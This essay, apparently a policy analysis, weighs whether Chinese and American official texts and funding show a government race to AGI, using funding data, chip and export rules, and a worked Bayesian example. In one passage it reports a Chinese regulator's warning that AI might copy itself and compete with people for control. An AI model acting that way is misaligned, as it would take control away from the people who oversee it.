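Fang and colleagues used language models to identify about 770,000 industrial policies among 3 million documents that Chinese governments issued between 2000 and 2022. To catch invented answers, they made the models quote the passage behind each answer, checked that the passage was in the document, and compared several models on the most important questions. They then matched the policies with firms' tax records.

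Firms in an industry that their city supported received 6 percent more in subsidies on average. They were also 2.3 percentage points more likely to have long-term debt, a sign that banks would lend to them. Among existing firms, the gain in subsidies was only 1.8 percent, so newcomers seem to have received much of the extra money. The benefits tended to come after the supportive document, as we would expect if the document led to the money.

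These effects are small. The average Chinese manufacturing industry received 629 million yuan a year in subsidies between 1998 and 2013, according to *How Do U.S. Firms Withstand Foreign Industrial Policies?* (Cen, Fos and Jiang, 2024). Six percent of that is about 38 million yuan, or $5 million. Because the two studies use different data, this is only a rough estimate of what a typical supportive document is worth. It is also a poor guide to a crash programme, which would be a rare exception among hundreds of thousands of routine notices.

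Fang and colleagues found subsidies in only 41 percent of the documents, and more often in local documents (48 percent) than in central ones (25 percent). Someone who reads only what Beijing publishes will therefore miss many of the subsidies. The models' classifications also depend heavily on definitions. The share of policies meant to promote strategic industries is 22 percent in the paper and 56 percent in the economists' own summary two months later.

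Cen and colleagues compared industries that the Five-Year Plans of 2001, 2006 and 2011 encouraged with industries the plans did not mention, before and after each plan. The number of firms grew by 14.5 percent more in the encouraged industries, and employment by 12.5 percent more. American factories in the same industries cut their workforces by about 5 percent, starting a year after each plan came out. American share prices in those industries did not fall until the year of publication, so investors had not anticipated the change.

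That is encouraging for anyone who reads plans for early notice, but the study can't show how often praise leads to money. The economists counted an industry as encouraged only if its subsidies then rose by more than those of the median industry, so they left out every industry that was praised in a plan and then neglected by the government.

It also matters which firms get the money. *Five-year plans, China finance and their consequences* (Chen, Li and Xin, 2017) found that under the four plans from 1991 to 2010, state-owned firms in supported industries raised more on the stock market and borrowed more from the big national banks, while private firms were crowded out. China's best-known model developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, are private. If this pattern still holds, a plan that favours AI might do little for the companies most likely to attempt AGI. The pattern may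 be weakening, however. Triolo wrote in the DigiChina forum in March 2026 that major banks had begun lending more to technology firms, with some aiming for growth of around 30 percent.

### From six mentions to fifty-two

The number of times a Five-Year Plan mentions AI does not reliably predict state spending on it. The 2021 plan, drafted before ChatGPT's release, mentions AI six times, compared with 52 in its successor. Yet in January 2025, while the 2021 plan was still in force, the industry and finance ministries oversaw the creation of a state fund worth 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) for early-stage AI projects, as Cao (2025) reported in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*.

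China's science budget has grown much more slowly than official mentions of AI. Central government spending on science and technology is due to rise by 10 percent this year, to more than 400 billion yuan, according to Asia News Network's *China's sci-tech spending to rise 10% this year* (2026). That is nearly twice the growth rate of central spending as a whole, but the figure covers every field of science, and outsiders struggle to separate out AI spending. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, an American federally funded research centre, tried to do so for 2018. It found $138 million of Chinese non-defence AI research spending that might be comparable with American figures, and concluded that public data supported credible comparisons only under narrow conditions.

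The number of AI mentions is a fair measure of how widely the leadership wants people to use AI. An official in a hospital system or a farm bureau can cite a mention when asking for funds, but the count doesn't show how much the official will get. It is also a poor measure of how concentrated resources will be, because a government could launch a crash programme with one paragraph.

### The 2017 plan and its megaproject

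The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. To carry it out, the science ministry created a "major project", usually called the AI megaproject outside China. The ministry published the project's terms in annual calls for proposals, beginning with *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南* (2018). The funding was modest.

| Call | Central government money (million yuan) | Research tasks |
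|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 870 | 16 |
| 2020 | 560 | 22 |
| 2021 | 534 | 21 |
| 2022 | 472 | 16 |

These calls add up to 2.44 billion yuan (roughly $350 million), close to ChinaTalk's figure of $300 million for the whole project. The ministry may have issued other calls, and it may not have spent everything it offered. In Xinhua's *China invests big in developing new generation AI-techs* (2020), a ministry official put the first two batches at 1 billion yuan, although the 2018 and 2020 calls together offered 1.43 billion.

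The ministry also divided the money among many projects and institutions. Under the 2018 rules it could fund up to 39 projects, which would have averaged about 22 million yuan each, and as many as ten institutions could share each project's money. In 2022 one task was to improve decisions in steel furnaces, and another was to make cranes at container ports at least 10 percent more productive. The ministry set aside a task for foundation models, the large systems behind chatbots, three months before ChatGPT appeared, but it invited up to eight teams to share the work for one year. The wording closest to general AI was in a 40 million yuan scheme for young scientists, which listed theory for "more general" (更为通用) AI among many topics and limited each project to 5 million yuan.

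Applicants for many of the tasks had to provide at least two yuan of other funding for each yuan from the state, so total spending was larger than the table shows. Companies would probably have spent some of that money anyway.

The successor programme has a grander name and follows the same pattern. NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026) is a June notice inviting the university's researchers to apply. The programme's stated aim is for China to lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications. Yet its first open call has six tasks, all on AI as a tool for scientists, and allows up to 43 projects. Applicants must now put in at least four yuan for every yuan of state money, and the call gives no total budget. The letters "AGI" appear in the call only once, in a performance target for data storage, as part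 of "AGI4S", apparently short for "AGI for science". The call's title refers to "open" projects (公开项目), so the programme's office may also award others without a public competition.

The megaproject was evidently not a crash programme, but its size was a poor predictor of what Chinese companies would achieve. DeepSeek's money came entirely from its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, until at least early 2025.

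### General AI and 1,024 chips

The Politburo's 2023 sentence on general AI led to a funding round. ChinaTalk reports that the industry ministry included general AI as a focus area, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. Projects were to build data centres with 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, by 2025. By then, American companies were building clusters of 100,000, about 100 times as large.

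The comparison slightly understates the Chinese effort. DeepSeek says it trained V3, the base for the model that startled Washington in January 2025, on 2,048 Nvidia chips, so a cluster half that size could support serious research, particularly on how to make domestic chips work together. Still, the ministry treated general AI as one promising technology among several and wasn't trying to outbuild anyone, which fits the mild verb the Politburo had used.

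### A meeting with Xi and a trillion yuan

Because of DeepSeek's success, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and then Xi within weeks. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that the best seats at Xi's meeting went to hardware firms such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD. Li had asked Liang's opinion of the upcoming Government Work Report. The finished report promised AI phones and computers and wide use of large models, and it repeated the previous year's AI+ initiative, but it contained nothing for AGI laboratories.

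An invitation of this kind signals that the party approves of private technology firms, which had reason to doubt that approval after a regulatory crackdown. It does not commit anyone to pay them, and the approval may not last. In 2013 an earlier premier courted Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and regulators later made his company a main target of that crackdown.

The Bank of China's January 2025 pledge of 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years to the AI industry looks far more substantial. The state-owned bank's chairman called large models a strategic pillar of national security, and officials from the main economic ministries attended the announcement. ChinaTalk's Believer treats this as clear evidence of commitment.

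But the trillion yuan includes loans, bonds, insurance and leasing as well as equity. Loans must be repaid, and a bank can meet part of such a pledge by relabelling loans it would have made anyway. The pledge also covers robotics, drones, new materials and biomanufacturing. Spread over five years, it comes to $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year that the backers of Stargate, an American data centre venture, said they intended to spend. The part most relevant to AGI is the bank's stated priority for computing centres in eight designated regions, and outsiders could check whether the centres are built.

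The state's 60 billion yuan fund is much smaller than the bank's pledge but better evidence of commitment, because it buys shares in companies and loses money if they fail. It is about 25 times the size of the four megaproject calls combined. Officials set it up three months before the Politburo's second AI session and gave details at a conference two weeks before the session, so an analyst waiting for Xi's speech would have learned of the priority after the state had committed the money.

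Private investment has been larger. In early 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) on cloud and AI hardware over three years, more than six times the size of the state fund. That averages about $17.5 billion a year, which is also small by American standards. Amazon alone spent $77.8 billion in 2024.

### What the AI+ targets measure

The AI+ initiative is the programme officials name most often when they explain what AI is for. The State Council's guideline of August 2025 sets targets of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. According to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence*, a legal briefing, these are penetration rates for "new-generation intelligent terminals and AI agents", though people often describe them as targets for AI adoption. Terminals are devices such as phones and computers, so replacing a broken phone with a model that has a built-in assistant could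 help meet the targets, and phone makers will ship such models regardless of the guideline.

Official figures for factories are much lower. By the end of 2025, just over 30 percent of manufacturers with revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI, according to state media reports relayed by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The government is not necessarily behind, because these figures measure something different. But a target is weak evidence of effort if officials can reach it by choosing what to count.

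Funding for AI+ includes central investment funds, local government bonds and "AI vouchers" that reduce what companies pay for computing power (China Daily, 2025). These measures help many users each buy a little computing power. This is real support for AI, but it is nearly the opposite of what a government would do if it wanted to gather its scarce chips for one enormous training run.

### Rules that change prices

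The policies on domestic chips, which Charles Sun of Yale describes in the DigiChina forum, are the clearest case of stated priorities turning into resources. The finance ministry has proposed that government bodies comparing bids treat the price of a domestic product as 20 percent lower than it is. A state university would then prefer a Chinese server at 1.2 million yuan to a foreign one at 1 million, because it would count the Chinese price as 960,000. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips have also reportedly had their power bills cut by up to half.

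Companies have responded. Alibaba's cloud business has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips, and Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon processors before the 2026 plan was final. Sun thinks they moved early because subsidies made it the cheapest choice and public contracts in practice require domestic hardware. American export controls were another strong reason, and it is hard to say how much each factor contributed.

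A price rule affects thousands of purchasing decisions without any further speeches. These rules match what the party has said at length about self-reliance, so its language on chips has been a good guide to spending. However, they reward the use of Chinese hardware for any purpose, whether the buyer is running a bank's customer service bot or trying to build AGI.

### Why the provinces overbuild

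Much of the money that follows a slogan is wasted, and Fang and colleagues help explain why. Before 2013, cities' choices of industry bore almost no relation to the central government's, but since then they have followed Beijing much more closely. The imitation is stronger in provinces where more cities compete for the same promotions, and in years when a city gets a new leader. It is weaker where local leaders have personal ties to their superiors and so have less need to impress them.

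Cities that copy others' industrial priorities do worse than the cities that adopt them first. The economists ranked cities by how early each began to support a given industry, and found that late starters attracted less new capital. Revenue and profit grew less at firms there, and fell at some. Late starters tended to choose industries in which they had no advantage, and to rely on plain subsidies and cheap land instead of research support or supply chains.

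Beijing's slogans about AI led to a lot of new computing power, but in a form that was of little use for training the largest models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build AI data centres to meet digital targets, often without checking whether there was enough electricity or demand. ChinaTalk reports an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in principle for several clusters of 100,000, but says they went to small and often underused centres.

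On 9 October 2026 the party and the cabinet issued guidelines to curb "swarm-like" rushes into high-tech sectors, Reuters reported in *China vows to curb tech investment bubbles, keep AI risks under check* (2026). Under the guidelines, officials responsible for major losses from blind investment will be held accountable. The guidelines also forbid the abuse of policies in the name of "new productive forces", Xi's term for growth through advanced technology. But they call for breakthroughs in AI theory, more computing power and full implementation of AI+, so the leadership has not lost interest in AI.

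The threat makes sense if leaders think their earlier encouragement worked too well. A mayor who builds an AI park gets credit when it opens. If it later stands empty, the mayor may already be working in another city. Fang and colleagues found that documents restraining an industry tend to appear after its firms have received heavy support. The October guidelines are therefore some evidence that large sums had gone into the fields they cover, which include drones and robots as well as AI.

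If Beijing enforces the rule, provincial announcements should become more informative. Until now, an official risked almost nothing by launching a general AI institute to please his superiors. An official who could lose his post over it will be more cautious, so more of the institutes that get built will be ones that somebody believes in. An analyst can judge whether the rule is being enforced by looking for officials whom the party has punished over a failed data centre.

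### Putin's remark

On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world. No leader's statement about AI has been quoted more. He also said that Russia would share its know-how with other countries, but people repeat that much less often. Six weeks earlier, China's State Council had published its AI plan, a long, dry document that few people outside the field have quoted.

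Russia adopted a national AI strategy two years after Putin's remark. The federal AI project that followed was budgeted at around 30 billion roubles, or about $400 million, over roughly four years. Google's capital spending in 2024 alone was more than a hundred times that. Russia has not produced a model close to the world's best. An American analyst who had taken the remark as a sign of a coming crash programme would have raised a false alarm.

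However, Russia's planned budget was about as large as that of China's megaproject. An analyst in 2020 could not have predicted from the two central governments' published research funding which country would become a serious competitor. China had big technology companies, many more engineers and city governments eager to spend, and none of these depended much on what its leader had said about AI.

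### A checklist for new texts

The cases above are few, and analysts remember them partly because they are striking, so this table lists features to look for and is not a scoring system.

| Feature of the text | Where resources went with it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A named office that pays | The 60 billion yuan fund, overseen by two ministries | Whether it buys shares, gives grants or only lends |
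| A sum of money | The megaproject calls | The amount per recipient, and how much recipients must add |
| A near deadline | The 2026 call, with applications due by 16 July | Whether the date is for paying money or only for reaching a goal, as with the 2030 targets |
| A test that recipients must pass | The 2022 foundation model task, where results on a common test decided who got further money | Whether officials can pass by redefining the measure, as they could with AI+ |
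| A rule that changes prices | The preference for domestic products and the cheaper power for domestic chips | Whether it is in force or still a proposal |
| A penalty for officials | The October 2026 guidelines, which followed a surge of local building | Whether the penalty is for doing too little or for spending too much |
| A limit on who benefits | None so far for AGI | Whether a few laboratories receive chips or money that others must give up |

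## Do the texts show China racing to AGI?

No published Chinese text has yet ordered anyone to give up chips or money for AGI. Some specialists still conclude from the public record that China is racing to build it, while others conclude from the same documents that it is not. Both arguments include steps that the documents can't support by themselves.

### The case for a race

The Jamestown Foundation made the fullest case in its October 2025 article, some of whose readings of individual phrases have already come up. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

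1. The State Council made general AI a research topic in 2017. Since 2020, cities, provinces and national research bodies have set up institutes, competitions and subsidies for it.
2. When Xi asks for "frontier" breakthroughs, or a ministry plans "general large models", they have AGI in mind.
3. Under the new whole-nation system, private companies carry out the party's aims, so Alibaba's stated pursuit of AGI is part of a state project.
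4. Spreading AI through the economy brings in money and public support, so official enthusiasm for applications is no sign of indifference to AGI.

Jamestown concludes that AGI is a top-priority project and that the leadership now considers it both attainable and necessary.

William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and their colleagues at CSET focus more on what Chinese scientists do than on what leaders announce. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* argues that exposing AI to real-world problems in that inland industrial city supports China's "march to general AI". If this route works, China could be pursuing AGI without the huge clusters that American companies build. The study forecast that Wuhan's computing centres would reach 30 exaflops in 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). The whole country had about 1,590 exaflops by the end of that year, according to Global Times' *China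 ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). If the two figures use the same measure, Wuhan's forecast capacity was about 2 percent of the national total, which is enough for serious experiments but less concentrated than we would expect in a crash programme.

Some new evidence this year supports the view that China is racing to AGI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the Five-Year Plan distinguishes general AI from "general large models", which makes it harder to believe that Beijing uses "general AI" to mean only versatile software. In September a top Chinese official called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026).

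### The case against

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue that China's leaders have never made AGI a national priority or target. They write that the leaders want AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports, and responded to the strong Chinese models of 2024 by promoting adoption. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that most influential policy advisers in China see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They don't say how many advisers this covers, so readers have to trust their familiarity with the field.

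ChinaTalk's staged debate, written in early 2025, also concluded that the Chinese government, at least, was not racing to AGI. The Skeptic pointed out that Baidu, a Chinese search company, demonstrated a chatbot in March 2023 and then waited months for permission to release it. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge of the party's science commission, had also said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer reasonably dismissed Ding's statement as diplomacy, since a racing government would tell foreigners the same thing. The wait for permission is stronger evidence against a race, though it delayed the public release and not necessarily the research.

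Kyle Chan offers reasons why Beijing might not want a race. Chinese policymakers are unsure that current methods will lead to AGI. They also seem to regard AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, whose benefits go to whoever uses it best. And many Chinese specialists doubt that the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting lead. At a Beijing summit on AGI in January 2026, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, argued that once someone has shown that a technical path works, Chinese teams can copy it quickly.

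Yao works for a company, so his remarks are indirect evidence of what the Politburo thinks. One official text also does not fit the comparison to electricity well. In 2025 China's cyberspace regulator warned that AI might one day undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", copy itself and compete with people for control, which are not risks that electricity poses. But the regulator gave no date, and a distant danger would not give China a reason to race to AGI.

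### How Washington has used the texts

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project its top recommendation. It wanted Congress to offer leading AI and data centre companies multi-year contracts, and the Pentagon to give their orders the highest priority. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The recommendation quotes no Chinese document. The best ones available then were weak grounds for a crash programme: the single sentence from the Politburo in April 2023, a topic near the end of a list from 2017, and some local plans.

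The intelligence agencies have been more restrained. Their March 2025 annual threat assessment reported that China sought to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The 2026 edition called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and again reported the 2030 aim, as The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports. These statements are about leadership in AI, which a country could achieve without building AGI.

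The date matches the State Council's 2017 plan, which Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) quotes as aiming to make China the "world's primary AI innovation centre" by 2030. The word translated as "primary", 主要, can mean "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles, so the phrase could also mean "a major world centre". China could become *a* major centre without displacing anyone. The agencies have secret sources and may have better grounds for the word "displace". If they relied mostly on the plan, they repeated a nine-year-old aspiration that predates ChatGPT, which is not evidence of a new decision.

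OpenAI gives the same date in its claim, quoted by ChinaTalk, that China is determined to overtake the United States by 2030. An official who hears the date from two intelligence assessments and a leading company may think she has three independent sources, but all three could be relying on one document.

### Weak steps on both sides

The argument for a race depends heavily on reading AGI into other words. Jamestown describes Xi's 2018 speech as a blueprint that "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". If a speech can leave out the term and praise factory applications and still be read as evidence of AGI ambitions, it is hard to think of one that would count against them. Alexander George's check on wartime propaganda can be applied here. If Xi had wanted world-class laboratories and better factories but had no particular interest in AGI, he would probably still have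 urged scientists into the "uncharted zones" of AI's frontiers, so the phrase can't show that he wanted AGI.

The new evidence from the Five-Year Plan is also evidence against Jamestown's habit of reading "general large models" as AGI, because the plan distinguishes the two. An argument that China is racing to AGI can rely on that distinction or treat the two terms as the same, but it should not do both.

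Jamestown also infers the party's view from that of Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive. Robin Li, who runs Baidu, has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to get there. Because chief executives disagree, the views of any one of them are not a reliable guide to the party's. Alibaba's ambitions are real and matter a great deal for what China might build, but they are weak evidence that the state has decided to race to AGI.

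Jamestown itself calls China's pursuit of AGI "not a quixotic moonshot" and describes research and adoption as advancing together, which doesn't fit a crash programme. So Jamestown could be right that AGI has a place in Beijing's strategy, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke could also be right that there is no race.

The weakest argument that China is not racing to AGI is that it spends far less than America. China plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years, Bloomberg reported in June, while American companies intended to spend $725 billion on AI this year, about twelve times as much per year. But the American money comes from companies that expect a profit, and Washington has no crash programme either. The difference in spending mostly reflects investors' confidence, and it overstates the gap because data centres cost less to build in China.

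A government's own budget shows its priorities better than a comparison with American spending does. Lenta.ru's *Партнер России потратит почти 300 миллиардов долларов на развитие ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of the Bloomberg report, notes that Beijing is going ahead even though debt has begun to force cuts elsewhere. The plan comes to 400 billion yuan a year, or roughly 0.3 percent of China's annual output. That is a very large share, given that the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of American output in its peak year. But the plan isn't a Manhattan Project for AGI, since the data centres will serve hospitals, shops and banks as well as laboratories.

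Some of the sceptical evidence is also old. When ChinaTalk published its debate, the Skeptic could say that no major Chinese startup was worth more than $3.3 billion and that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips. Since then MiniMax, a startup that says it is pursuing AGI, has listed its shares in Hong Kong, and national AI computing capacity rose 177 percent in the year to June 2026. ChinaTalk warned that its conclusions were a snapshot, and in a later article it doubts the reading it once favoured. A 2026 essay in The Wire China goes further, calling it a "misconception" that China is not serious about AGI and citing the quality of Moonshot's recent Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. However, the Skeptic had already conceded that some startups were ambitious. Better models show that those startups are succeeding, but not that Beijing has decided to pursue AGI.

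ChinaTalk also sets a high bar, testing whether officials believe AI will probably surpass people in nearly every field within years rather than decades. A leadership that expected AGI around 2045 and worked steadily towards it would fail this test, but Washington would still want to know about that effort.

### Mirror-imaging

Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival thinks as you do. In September 1962, American intelligence agencies judged that Moscow was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, largely because the risk seemed out of proportion to anything the Soviet Union could gain, but the missiles were already arriving. The analysts' reasoning was sensible, but it assumed that Soviet leaders would weigh the risk as Americans did.

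Chan sees the same habit in Washington today. Many American officials believe that the first country to build AGI will gain an unbeatable military advantage. If that is true, any competent rival must be racing, so officials who believe it need very little evidence from Chinese texts to conclude that China is. An official who expected AI to spread like the internet would find the same texts much less alarming. The disagreement about China is therefore partly a disagreement about AI, which better translations can't settle.

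In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian thinks anxiety about losing also leads people to believe selected evidence that confirms their fear. She found nobody in Washington who could tell her clearly how large an American lead would be enough. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) has often heard very clever people in the AI industry say they are not China experts before defending a strategy that depends on understanding China.

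Sceptics can mirror-image too, by looking for clusters of 100,000 chips, closed models and predictions of AGI within two years, which are signs of a race run the way OpenAI and Anthropic would run it. A Chinese race might instead rely on robots, brain-inspired methods and cheaper training, as CSET's researchers suspect it does. American Affairs similarly complains that Americans grade the competition by their "own preferred rubric" of benchmarks, data centres and AGI timelines. It warns that this risks complacency, because China became a major industrial competitor by selling good enough products very cheaply.

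One way to guard against this is to ask what Beijing would do if it were racing, given its own fears and shortages, and compare that with what it does.

### Chan's three tests

In February 2026 Chan proposed three indicators based on behaviour. If Beijing were racing to AGI, he argued, it would import as many Nvidia H200 chips as possible, take over data centres from companies such as Alibaba to centralise computing, and push Chinese laboratories to stop releasing their best models openly. None of this was happening at the time.

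The H200 is not Nvidia's newest chip, but it is more useful for training than any Chinese alternative. Washington began allowing sales to approved Chinese buyers after December 2025. Feng (2026) reports in *Game-changer?* that in July Beijing was ready to let companies buy a limited number, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", but wanted them to use Chinese processors to run finished models. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these chips to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

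This is the best of Chan's tests because Beijing is giving up something valuable. The stockpile would fill six clusters of 100,000 chips. Chinese companies plainly want the chips, since the unofficial price of an eight-chip H200 server had roughly tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan. A government that put AGI ahead of everything else would probably not leave them in warehouses. It might do so if it feared that Washington would later cut off supplies, or if it expected a race lasting ten or fifteen years and wanted its own chipmakers to survive. The blocked imports are strong evidence against a sprint over the next year or two but much weaker evidence against a longer effort.

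Centralised computing has changed more since February. In April the leadership made a national computing network one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water and power, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). Officials now monitor computing power nationwide. By the end of 2025 a national platform tracked 1,129 facilities and could allocate work to 110,000 petaflops, about 7 percent of the total.

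The platform's seven percent does not amount to a takeover, and there are no reports that Beijing has taken data centres from Alibaba or Tencent. The platform is also growing in a direction that doesn't suit a crash programme. So far the network mostly helps small users find spare capacity. Xinhua reports that the platform's marketplace serves more than 10,000 businesses and offers over 300 large models. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) describes a decades-long project to make computing as easy to use as a light switch.

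Beijing has moved furthest on the open release of models. In July Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now also called Z.ai) limits on overseas access to the most advanced models. The limits could cover open models and ones not yet released, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that heads of Chinese laboratories said the same month that the government had not pressured them to close their models.

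On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) of any model that passes one of three thresholds:

- It took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached this, and the largest used about a fifth as many.
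- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, a measure of size. Only four Chinese models do, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures, such as performance or use.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes narrower curbs, with size and ranking thresholds that apply to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or social stability.

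The draft also has large exceptions. It doesn't cover technology that is already public, and the ministry promised automatic licences for open-source work. Foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website or app would not count as an export. Until the rules are final, companies must register exports of the listed technologies. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a state media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so for open releases by 22 October. The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal on 3 December. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not stopping the flow of models now but is making clear that it can.

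This moves one of Chan's indicators, though it is weak evidence about AGI. Beijing had other reasons to act. It had recently forced Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a Chinese startup that had moved to Singapore, and officials feared that foreigners could use AI to attack Chinese computer systems. The same draft covers solar panels and gene therapies, so Beijing also seems to be seeking leverage over its trading partners.

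Chan's third test was also always the weakest. A country that is behind loses little by publishing its models, and gains users, goodwill and free improvements from developers abroad. China could be racing and still release everything until it took the lead. An analyst would learn much more from a final rule without the automatic licences, particularly if regulators refused a licence for a model that was ahead of the American ones.

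### How far should the evidence move an estimate?

An example with invented probabilities shows how differently these kinds of evidence should count. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that China has begun a crash programme for AGI. She then considers two possible events: a national plan that mentions AGI, and an order to pool the country's computing power for a few laboratories.

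| What she sees | Chance if there is a programme | Chance if there is none | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan mentions AGI | 90% | 60% | 7.3% |
| The pooling order | 70% | 3% | 55% |
| Both, if independent | 63% | 1.8% | 65% |
| The plan mentions AGI, but there is no order | 27% | 58% | 2.4% |

China would have a programme in 50 of 1,000 such cases. The plan would mention AGI in 45 of those 50 and in 570 of the other 950, since most governments that admire AI would write such a plan. The mention therefore raises her estimate only to 7.3 percent (45 out of 615). The order would appear in 35 of the 50 cases with a programme and in only 28 or 29 of the other 950, so it raises her estimate above 50 percent.

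Multiplying the two together to get 65 percent is wrong because it treats the plan and the order as independent once she knows whether there is a programme. In China, officials who draft an order look for a national plan to cite, so an order is much more likely to follow a plan that mentions AGI, whatever the leadership's real aim. One enthusiastic party office might also have inspired both. Suppose the plan would mention AGI in 95 percent of the cases with both a programme and an order, and in 90 percent of those with an order but no programme. Her estimate after seeing both is then only 56 percent, about one point higher than after seeing the order alone.

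Her result also depends heavily on the 3 percent chance of such an order without a crash programme. A government short of chips might pool them for ordinary reasons, such as helping universities or keeping hospital systems running. If the chance were 15 percent instead, the order would raise her estimate from 5 percent to only 20. She should therefore check what the order is for before she reacts.

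The bottom row of the table is closest to the situation in December 2026. The Five-Year Plan mentions general AI, and nobody has published an order of this kind. On these numbers, her estimate should fall from 5 percent to 2.4 percent. But a racing government might keep the order secret. If it would publish one only 30 percent of the time, the lack of a published order is much weaker evidence against a race, and her estimate ends at 5.4 percent, slightly above where it started.

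## How do American words look from Beijing?

An estimate like this depends on how often a government that isn't racing would use the same words. American readers can check this for their own country, where they can usually find out who ordered what and who paid. In October 2026, an analyst in Beijing who tracked word counts in Washington's official texts for signs of a dash to AGI would have been alarmed.

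On 29 September President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Scholars had used "superintelligence" since the 1990s for machines that do not yet exist. According to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 1998 as an intellect far smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Within days, a new task force under the director of national intelligence also had the term in its name. Under the methods specialists use to read *People's Daily*, this counts as a new fixed formulation from the top leader, with officials repeating it and a high-level body in charge.

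### What the order changed

Trump's order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set, so even a spam filter counts. The order doesn't change any statutes or existing regulations, contracts or grants, and the only cost it assigns is for its own publication.

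It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. That deadline fell on 28 November, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the old definition on 6 December.

The task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, came five days after the order. In his announcement, reproduced in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026), Trump asks it to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The White House disclosed no budget for it. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter gives it 120 days to report on risks to banks, power grids, farming and the water supply, among other things. It must also consider whether AI laboratories should have to tell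 the government about security breaches. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports, but his job so far is to write a report, mostly about things that could go wrong.

Agencies have mostly complied, though unevenly. Giella found that the State Department calls its programme on AI supply chains a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" on a page that uses "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed have "AI" in their names. VOA, the state broadcaster, has written "SI (commonly known as artificial intelligence or AI)", while the expert it interviewed kept saying "AI".

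Suppose, with invented figures, that agencies published 1,000 pages mentioning AI in September and another ten mentioning superintelligence. In October they replace "AI" with "superintelligence" on 700 of the 1,000. A search for "superintelligence" now finds 710 pages, 71 times as many, although the pages cover the same subjects. The analyst can correct for this by adding the counts for the two terms. The total is 1,010 in both months, so the government is writing about AI as much as before.

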